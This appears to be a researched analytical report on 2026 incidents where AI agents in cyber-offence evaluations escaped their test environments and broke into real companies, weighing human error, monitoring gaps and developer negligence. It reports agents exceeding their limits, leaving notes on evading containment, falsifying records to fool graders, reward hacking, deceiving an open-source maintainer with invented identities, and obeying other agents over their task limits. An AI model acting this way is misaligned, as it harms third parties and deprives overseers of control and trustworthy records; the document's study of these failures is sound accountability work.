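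Some security researchers think Hugging Face should have stopped the attack sooner. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Hugging Face's tools detected the attack but did not page anyone in time, and one stolen credential gave access to several systems. Kyle Ryan of the security start-up Pensar called it "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. These weaknesses help explain how far the agents got, but not how they left OpenAI's network.

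### 16 to 21 July: how OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew which AI model was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data.

OpenAI found the answer through an alert about a different attack. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual login activity connected with the package server. Agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool.

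On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. From these details, the two companies worked out that they were dealing with the same incident, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had not gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems, it is unclear when OpenAI would have made the connection.

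OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already caught the intruder and told the public. OpenAI also said that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment", but did not mention that 16 days earlier its staff had found agents in control of the server on which much of that isolation depended. It described the July outage at Black Hat on 5 August and the 27 June alert in its technical report three weeks later.

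### Reports of earlier warnings

Other claims about what OpenAI knew come from unnamed insiders. The Stack relayed a Financial Times report, published soon after the admission, that somebody had warned OpenAI that its way of training models might end in a "breakaway hacking incident". The warning reportedly followed tests in which models had shown they could escape their environments and attempt real damage. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* reproduces the opening of the Financial Times article, which draws on more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter and attributes the warning to "some" of them. The article also says the breach "freaked out" OpenAI's testing and security staff but did not surprise them.

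Reuters also reported, in a passage quoted in *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, that three people said an agent had left notes on OpenAI's infrastructure explaining how agents could free themselves from the company's restrictions. One of the three said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The notes may well be part of the message board that OpenAI described in August. If so, they are already covered by the May and June warnings and should not be counted as another. The claim about monitoring would be more serious if true, but it comes from only one person.

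OpenAI has responded to these reports only in general terms. It acknowledged The Stack's questions about its sandboxes and monitoring but did not answer them. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, a spokesperson told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples when asked. The technical report does not address the alleged warning about training, but it confirms that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the breach. This makes it plausible that someone foresaw the danger, but it does not establish that the warning reached anyone who could change the training.

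The evidence that OpenAI's engineers understood the general risk is firmer. On 1 July, four days after the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue, Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI said in a public talk on sandboxes for agents that powerful models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" and try to take control of the machine they run on. Nothing suggests that he knew about the alert. He recommended a stronger kind of isolation for each agent, which OpenAI did not require in this research environment until 20 July. However, The Stack observed that the weak point was the connection between the isolated environment and the outside.

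### How much hindsight explains

Hindsight tends to make early signs look clearer than they were at the time. This objection is strongest for the May sighting and the June alert. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. The Decoder also reports that others told Reuters the company ran many evaluations at once and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. One more misbehaving agent may therefore not have stood out.

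Judging the on-call staff fairly would also require knowing how many alerts of this kind they handled in June and how many proved harmless, which OpenAI has not published. If they saw dozens a week and nearly all were harmless, letting the run continue was an ordinary judgement that turned out badly, but it looks careless if agents rarely scanned the network.

Stopping that run would not have been enough by itself either, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs and worked through a rebuilt server. Preventing the breach would probably have required a different response, such as cutting the agents off from the package server altogether. OpenAI took that step on 20 July and could have taken it on 5 July. It had acknowledged that its new controls would slow research.

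The danger of the restart was already clear on 7 July, because responders had just confirmed that agents under test had seized control of a shared server. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models are now so capable "in so many dimensions" that it is possible to lose track of any one of them, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. That might excuse surprise at a skill that nobody was looking for, but ExploitGym existed to measure the skill in question.

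OpenAI has conceded part of the charge, in a technical report and a shorter website summary published on the same day. In the report, it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote "should" instead of "could", admitting that it ought to have responded earlier. It also listed weaknesses in how it escalated early signs as a contributing cause there, and mentioned the May sighting in particular. OpenAI doesn't say in either document who should have acted on that sighting.

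## Tests that were left connected to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach Hugging Face. In tests of models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and Moonshot, and in a test by the British government's AISI, the models already had internet access. What happened in these tests therefore depended less on the models' skill and more on the choices of the people who set up and watched the tests. These cases are the strongest evidence for human error, but the errors differed, and AISI had opened its connection deliberately.

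### Anthropic's review of its old tests

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar events in its own records. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day after seeing signs of trouble, and had found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude, Anthropic's model, could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations, one of which was hit in four runs.

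Irregular provided the environments for all six runs, and the earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the victims on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and says the trouble usually started hundreds of steps into a run. A reviewer who read a sample of the records could reasonably have missed it, but that doesn't excuse missing the open connection, which anyone could have found by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. Anthropic also needed only about a day to find the incidents once it looked, although by then it knew from OpenAI's breach what to look for.

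### The instructions and the open connection

Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation and, falsely, that it had no internet access. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Anthropic wrote the instructions, and Irregular provided the environment that contradicted them. Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally, but also that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that the tests typically had internet access.

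If that person is right, "misconfiguration" is slightly misleading, because it suggests that an engineer chose a wrong setting. The two companies seem to have run the test on different assumptions, and either could have discovered this by asking the other.

Irregular adds that, in the scenario it discusses most, the model's instructions gave the internal network addresses where it should find its target. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation. In a handful of runs, they attacked a real website, which nobody had told them to do. The open connection made these attacks possible but not likely, so it can't fully explain them.

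### Three incidents and three models

The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. The fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real web domain. Irregular normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but it missed this little-known domain. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data.

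In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped the attack. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Early in the run it reasoned that on the real internet this would be an actual attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then wrongly concluded that the environment was staged. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date on the machines, in 2026, as proof of staging. When automated scanners began installing the package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted parts of the exercise and never reconsidered its conclusion.

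The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malicious code. Anthropic believes the company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Mythos 5 obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems, although it had no information about the company when it published the package.

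Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised what was going on. Mythos 5 had looked for a phone number and tried several ways to get the money to pay for one, just to register an account. Anthropic considers this less than ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

The third model, an internal Anthropic research model, also failed to reach its fictional target. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application, which had basic, well-known weaknesses. For most of the run, it assumed that everything it reached was simulated. Later it noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without prompting, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner.

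The newest model thus behaved best, and Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. It also warns that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios and came across different evidence. Anthropic's description of the Mythos 5 run includes nothing like the stray cloud account that showed the third target was real. Two of the three models also appear in only one run each.

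### Other developers' models in Irregular's tests

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet in the same way. They too had been told they had no internet access. One of them attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

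Meta blamed Irregular's setup and said its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved no sophisticated attack, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Mann that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the third party's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta's brief statement gives outsiders little basis for comparing Muse Spark's reaction with Claude's.

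Google confirmed its own case on 18 September. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had entered three websites in May after it misidentified them as part of the authorised test environment. Google said the model stopped each time it identified a system as belonging to a real company. Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment and said it had caused no damage, as Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports.

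Gemini's exercise, like one of Claude's, involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The two models probably faced the same scenario. If they did, Opus 4.7 carried on in a situation where Gemini stopped, and the open connection cannot explain that difference. However, the comparison relies on Google's description of its own model, and Gemini stopped only after it had got in.

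The number of incidents is in dispute. Woodward, the Surrey professor, rejected Irregular's claim that the later disclosures all concern one issue, saying in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". His way of counting is better for measuring harm, since each company whose systems a model enters has its own losses and repairs. Irregular's post describes attacks on one domain and on one other site with a somewhat similar name, which is hard to reconcile with the three companies that Google later confirmed.

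Woodward also pointed out that it is easy to misread the post's reassurance that Irregular had no evidence of anyone breaching a customer's systems or leaking a customer's data. Irregular's customers are the AI developers, so the reassurance does not cover the companies that the models attacked.

### The checks that would have caught the fault

Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely:

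- It and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began.
- They could have monitored the logs while the tests were running.
- Both could have reviewed the models' transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly afterwards.
- The instructions could have told Claude that it had internet access, which might have changed how it treated the real systems it met.
- The instructions could have explained which systems were in scope, in which case Claude probably wouldn't have gone online at all.

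Precautions against these incidents required no new technology and no prediction of what Claude would do, so these cases strongly support the charge of human error. Irregular itself believes better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind.

Anthropic may be too optimistic about the last item on its list. AISI told its agents which systems were in and out of bounds, and some still acted against outsiders. This was not a full trial of Anthropic's idea, because the instructions didn't explain the use of the internet, but it suggests that clear instructions are a weaker safeguard than cutting off internet access.

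Irregular proposes to check its fictional names again before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Woodward complained that Irregular had given three explanations for the overlap: an oversight by its staff, the obscurity of the domain, and the possibility that a domain appears after someone has designed the test. He thought the new check would directly address only the last. It might also catch a domain that staff had missed the first time. Although closing the internet connection would have stopped all three Claude incidents, rechecking names would not have prevented the other two. Nobody owned the package name in the Mythos 5 case until the model registered it, and the research model found its victim by scanning the internet.

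Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, criticized Irregular's argument that existing tools cannot separate a model's legitimate attacks from its illegitimate ones. "Seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services," he told The Record. Anthropic and the other developers could have asked about this problem before buying the services.

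### The connection that AISI opened on purpose

AISI knew its agents could reach the internet. The dispute here is over whether it was reasonable to give them access.

The incidents took place from 25 to 28 July. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which contained it. AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

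On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm about data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days before the alarm.

A misconfiguration contributed to this case, but it was in the task, not the internet connection. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to the agent within the intended limits. AISI thinks models are more likely to overstep limits when a task is nearly impossible. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so the error only partly explains their behaviour.

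The results also differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

OpenAI's statement of 4 August describes the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The server did not work as planned, and there is no evidence that any outside system used it. AISI considered both actions unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real services outside the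 test network.

Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but that AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Willison was more critical in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), the page of his blog that collects these cases. He was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets when the developers' filters were also switched off.

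AISI's practice in its other evaluations supports Willison. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all of them, so it knew how to give agents limited access. A list of approved download sites would have let the agents download most tools. It would also have made the test less like a real attack, which is a drawback for an institute whose job is to find out what criminals could do with a model.

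### Kimi K3 and the disputed default

Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3's defensive skills when the model reached the internet, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. Moonshot developed the model but was not running the test. The Star's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026) reports that a Moonshot representative did not immediately comment when Bloomberg asked, so the competing accounts come from Frontier and AISI.

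The two accounts differ on whose job it was to close the connection, but in both it was open by mistake. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier did not intend the model to have internet access. If a tool leaves agents online by default, its maker should warn users prominently. But a company that tests hacking models for a living should also check its connections, whatever the default is.

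Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, argued that the episode was worrying because Kimi K3 lacks guardrails and anyone can download it, which "makes this a very good hacking model". The test is weak evidence for that, because Kimi K3 copied a published solution from GitHub, which takes no hacking skill. NIST's trials on practice networks are a much better guide to what it can do in an attack. The episode better supports a point in Frontier's own post, quoted in *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China’s Kimi Broke Out* (2026), that test designers should expect models to probe their environment and to pursue the score instead of what the evaluator wanted.

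OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor and stop the models they run. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 publicly and could not do this for a copy that someone else was running, so only Frontier could have ended the test.

### Cases that misconfiguration does not explain

Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that "the details point to human error on this one." This is largely right for the tests in Irregular's environments, but a faulty setup does not explain several other incidents of 2026.

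| Case | How the models got online | Does a setup mistake explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Open by mistake | It explains the access, but not why some models stopped and others carried on |
| Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 | Open by mistake; the parties dispute whose | Yes, as far as the access goes |
| AISI's test | Allowed on purpose | No, though faulty instructions contributed in some runs |
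| OpenAI's web-research agents | Allowed on purpose, within limits | No |
| OpenAI's test that led to the Hugging Face breach | Gained by the models | No; they got past controls meant to isolate them |

The web-research agents' activity became public in September. Willison describes a report by four outside researchers who found that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, websites that any visitor can edit. The agents were apparently working on research tasks that required the web, so OpenAI could not simply have cut the connection. Instead, the limit on what they could do online failed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents, along with unsuccessful attempts to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts.

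The table is probably incomplete. In an update on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI mentioned that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into a few accounts during other evaluations.

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. He thought the incidents had one failure in common, which was that "they weren't being monitored". Inadequate monitoring applies to more of the cases than misconfiguration does, and it is still a human failure. Martin's statement is too strong if taken literally, because OpenAI's tools had raised alerts in June and AISI's general monitoring eventually caught its agents. But AISI, Anthropic and Irregular all lacked live monitoring that could recognise when an attack had left the exercise. AISI had the least excuse for this,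 because it knew from the start that its agents were online.

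## What the models' own conduct contributed

A faulty server or an open connection explains how agents could reach outside systems, but not why they attacked them. OpenAI's breach offers the most evidence of why, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and the company kept the records. In their analyses, OpenAI and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research both describe agents that recognised they were going beyond their task and carried on.

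### What the outside investigators examined

Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI's offices three times, on terms agreed with the company. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, from which they recovered more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether any agents were missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact source of 93 and a likely author for six more, which suggests that few agents are missing.

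The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they had copies of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search them for particular kinds of behaviour, and then checked selected passages themselves. Relying on GPT-5.6 Sol is the study's biggest weakness, because it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators caught GPT-5.6 Sol making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

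The investigators could not run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away, and their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. To protect its trade secrets, OpenAI removed some figures and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many other passages are paraphrases. Some agents tried to falsify the records of their actions to deceive the automated grader, and the investigators may have missed some of the changes.

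The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable despite all this. Claims about motives need more caution, partly because the text a model writes while reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes its behaviour.

### Agents that knew the attack was out of bounds

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly.

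The computer scientist Cal Newport sees nothing rogue in the agents' conduct, because systems built for ExploitGym are designed to get round restrictions and break into servers. His argument is weakened by the instructions, since Wijk and colleagues report that each agent was told to attack its target through one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The test explains why the agents were ready to attack software, but they were not asked to attack whatever they could find.

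The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts to see whether agents thought attacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. They saw none conclude that it was, and agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended. One noted that the user had authorised only the "target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

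This is a small sample for judging 700 agents, but it shows that some of them could tell where the exercise ended. It is less clear whether Anthropic's models could, because they had false information about their internet access.

Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. OpenAI quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. While the agents were breaking into a real company's servers, one proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. Another rejected the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first dropped it.

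No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way of reaching anyone. An evaluator could easily supply a reporting channel, but these agents never looked for one, so it is uncertain how many would have used it.

### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were after something other than the answers to the test, though many people have compared the breach to a student stealing exam answers. They had the model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several per agent. Ninety-seven were interested in how the test's automated grader worked, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five had an assignment from another agent, and 21 were trying to help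 other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

The agents took an interest in the grader even though most of them already had the correct flags, which they had obtained by a shortcut within hours. They had read about ExploitGym's second condition and expected the grader to disqualify them, not knowing that OpenAI had left that condition out. They could have submitted their flags and passed, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

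The models cheated despite the rule against it. They worked to make the cheating look legitimate, and that effort escalated into the attack. The instructions that Wijk and colleagues describe were mainly about what counts as a pass, and such rules may work differently from rules about whom an agent may harm.

Messages from other agents also weakened what restraint there was. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first resumed as if someone with authority had given permission. Other agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn about the grader.

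### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to tasks that the agents could not complete. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Part of that gap is unsurprising, since an agent that can solve its task does not need help. Having an unsolved task was also not enough by itself to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these July runs. If it spread the tasks evenly, thousands of agents must have had one of the 198, yet only about 1,200 used the board.

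Nobody knows exactly how many tasks are impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 30 to 40% from ExploitGym's designers, well above OpenAI's 22%. The two figures are compatible if models passed some impossible tasks by taking shortcuts, which OpenAI's version accepted.

Agents that reasoned more were also more likely to end up on the board. Each agent had a budget for how much text it could generate during its task, and OpenAI gave some agents budgets far beyond anything its customers can use, to find the upper limit of their skill. The company also reports that some agents turned to riskier methods as they used more reasoning effort. But a longer run also gives an agent more chances to come across the board, so the trend does not prove that long reasoning makes a model less scrupulous.

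### What training had rewarded

AI developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes behavior that earned a high score more likely, even if that behavior was cheating.

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found cases in which agents had been rewarded for getting around a task's limits. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no way to set one, so the task was unintentionally impossible with the tools provided. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time that way and received a reward.

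The records also show that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication stayed roughly level overall, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that this grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which models learn to divide up a job using a tool made for the purpose, and that they then applied the habit where they had no such tool and no permission.

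On 8 August, before OpenAI published any of this, Willison suspected that the key to the breach was that the trouble began while a new model was still in training. His suspicion looks well founded, because the research model had trained with access to the first message board, and its agents built another soon after OpenAI's repairs.

The evidence that training was a cause is still partly circumstantial. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed" to the model's later conduct, and it does not report training a similar model without them for comparison. Outsiders have not checked the training records. But the finding is easier to believe because OpenAI had little to gain from tracing part of the problem to its own work.

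An OpenAI model also overstepped its limits outside ExploitGym. According to Fortune (2026), a separate internal model got around its sandbox restrictions to post benchmark results on GitHub, although its instructions were to send them to an internal Slack channel. There was no swarm of other agents to influence this model.

### The same test with production safeguards

In the original evaluations, the models had only brief, general instructions. Attempts to compromise infrastructure fell a hundredfold when OpenAI switched to the software and standing instructions of its commercial products. The instructions for Codex, its coding product, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI also tested a separate model that reviews risky actions before they take effect, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it checked.

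The hundredfold figure is a best case, and it comes from experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary. The company changed the software and the instructions together, so nobody can tell which change produced the result. It does not say which model it tested. By 25 July it had shut down the research model behind most of the attack, so the figure may come from a model that was easier to restrain.

Even a hundredfold reduction in lapses might not have prevented the breach. After one agent posted the Hugging Face credentials, hundreds joined in. When tens of thousands of agents run at once and can copy one another, a rare lapse can still spread.

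Even so, an effect this large suggests that the attack was not inevitable. It also suggests that the environment was not the whole cause, because instructions to stay within bounds only help if the model tends to follow them. Agents in the same environment also behaved differently from one another, and a few refused to take part.

There is no good way to say what percentage of the breach came from the model and what percentage came from the environment. Suppose, in an invented example, that a persistent model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs in the bare test setup but in only one with production safeguards, while a more cautious model misbehaves in one run in either setup. Adding the safeguards or using the cautious model would each have prevented 99 of the 100 cases, so the environment's share and the model's share would add up to 198%.

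OpenAI could reasonably have changed both factors. Some production safeguards block the attacks that the test has to measure, but an instruction to leave other people's systems alone does not. OpenAI could therefore have included one and still learned how well its models exploit the target programs.

### Misconduct as the developer's failure

People who stress human error have a strong reply to this evidence, because people decide how to train a model. OpenAI trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents. It rewarded some of the cheating, used a test whose designers had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and gave agents enormous budgets to spend on those tasks. It had not reliably taught the agents to stop when a task was broken. On this view, Newport's verdict that the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness" applies to the training as well as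 the test environment.

OpenAI's remedies support the reply, because they are changes that engineers make. The company is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. OpenAI says that many of the methods were in development before the breach.

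People can be responsible for a bad result of their work without having chosen it, but how much blame they deserve depends on what they could have foreseen. Nobody at OpenAI decided to train a model that would break into other companies. The company says that in training at this scale, unstable systems and subtle setup errors make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. It adds that users often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish ingenuity from cheating. It saw the rise in cheating clearly only after the breach, once it knew what to look for and had improved its monitors accordingly.

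OpenAI could have foreseen reward hacking in general. Its own summary describes an experiment from about a decade ago in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack would have been much harder to predict, and OpenAI calls this the first known case of its kind. But a developer does not have to predict the exact form of the misconduct to know that a persistent model that tends to cheat needs close watching during a hacking test.

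Treating misconduct as a training failure also means that a developer cannot put the whole blame on an outside evaluator when its model attacks a third party through an open connection. Irregular may have to answer for the connection, but it had no part in deciding what Anthropic's or Meta's training rewarded. OpenAI trained the models, ran the test and owned the network in its own case, so it has no outside evaluator to share the blame with.

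### Three meanings of "the model did it"

The writer Venkatesh Rao says descriptions of the breach range from the birth of an autonomous machine civilisation to an ordinary security failure involving a badly isolated test. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the model did it", which can be a claim about physical causes, intentions or moral responsibility.

The models were a physical cause of the break-in, since they produced the commands that entered Hugging Face's systems and no person typed or approved them. That does not settle much about who is responsible, because the shared server, the exposed credentials and OpenAI's decision to restart the test were also among the causes. A falling roof tile causes an injury in the same sense, and the roofer may still be at fault.

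Intention is a stronger claim, because it means the model was pursuing a goal and chose actions because they seemed likely to achieve it. Astral Codex Ten argues that training on tasks gives a model such goals, so that it "wants" to succeed at the task in front of it and to gain abilities that help it succeed in general. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that talking this way is useful in practice, since treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour better than treating them as mere statistical machinery.

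The transcripts give this some support. When one route failed, agents tried others to reach the same goal, and they asked for help, divided up the work and weighed the downsides. But their intentions were less orderly than a human plotter's. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. OpenAI describes agents that stopped pursuing their own tasks. There is also little sign that they intended to harm Hugging Face, which they treated as a place to look for information.

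Critics object that describing agents as having intentions misleads people. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the episode as the rise and fall of agent "civilizations", the neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that Patel had confused a program with a person, according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Seth also worried such stories could "distract attention from the lax sandboxing and evaluation protocols". Patel defended his wording. Both sides have a point, since it can be useful to predict an agent's behavior from its goals and still wrong to credit it with feelings such as loyalty or courage.

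Moral responsibility requires more than intention. A dog that bites a postman intends to bite him, in the everyday sense, but people blame the owner because the dog cannot understand why biting is wrong or answer for it. The agents are a harder case because some of them wrote that the attack was unethical. But a model trained on human writing can produce that sentence without understanding it or caring about what it means, and the transcripts are not enough to determine whether these agents understood or cared.

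Even if an agent did bear some responsibility, OpenAI would be no less responsible, because responsibility is not a fixed amount divided between the parties. For example, a manager who had been paying bonuses for breaking a rule is still responsible when an employee knowingly breaks it.

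## Negligence claims against a developer

When an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may want the agent's developer to pay for the cleanup. In the United States, the most general way to seek compensation is to sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The company must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind for which courts award money.

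In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that clearly applies to AI developers today. In his view, courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, not whether its model did. The model's conduct still matters, but as a danger the developer should have guarded against.

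### The duty of care

Anyone who does something risky generally owes reasonable care to the people they might foreseeably injure, including strangers. Hugging Face would therefore not need a contract with OpenAI to sue it. It also would not matter that OpenAI was running an internal test and had not sold the model to anyone. Ramakrishnan considers this an advantage of negligence over product liability, the rules on defective goods, which generally apply only when a company has sold or distributed something.

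An evaluator can owe a duty of care too. Ramakrishnan sees a compelling case for holding a commercial testing firm liable alongside the developer if the firm fails badly enough. But he suggests that courts might hold such firms liable only for gross negligence, and that non-profit safety testers should perhaps have immunity. His example is a firm that fails to notice a model's dangerous tendencies. Irregular's failure was different because it supplied the environment from which models attacked outsiders, and special protection seems harder to justify for that.

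### What the developer should have foreseen

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would have taken, given the dangers it knew or should have known about. Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, the lawyer Colin Zick wrote in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026) that the company's choices were beginning to look like a failure of reasonable care. OpenAI had deliberately disabled safety classifiers and run models with hacking skills in an environment that did not contain them, and the breach harmed a company that had no part in the test. Disabling the classifiers is the easier choice to defend, but a reasonable company that did so would have put more effort into containment.

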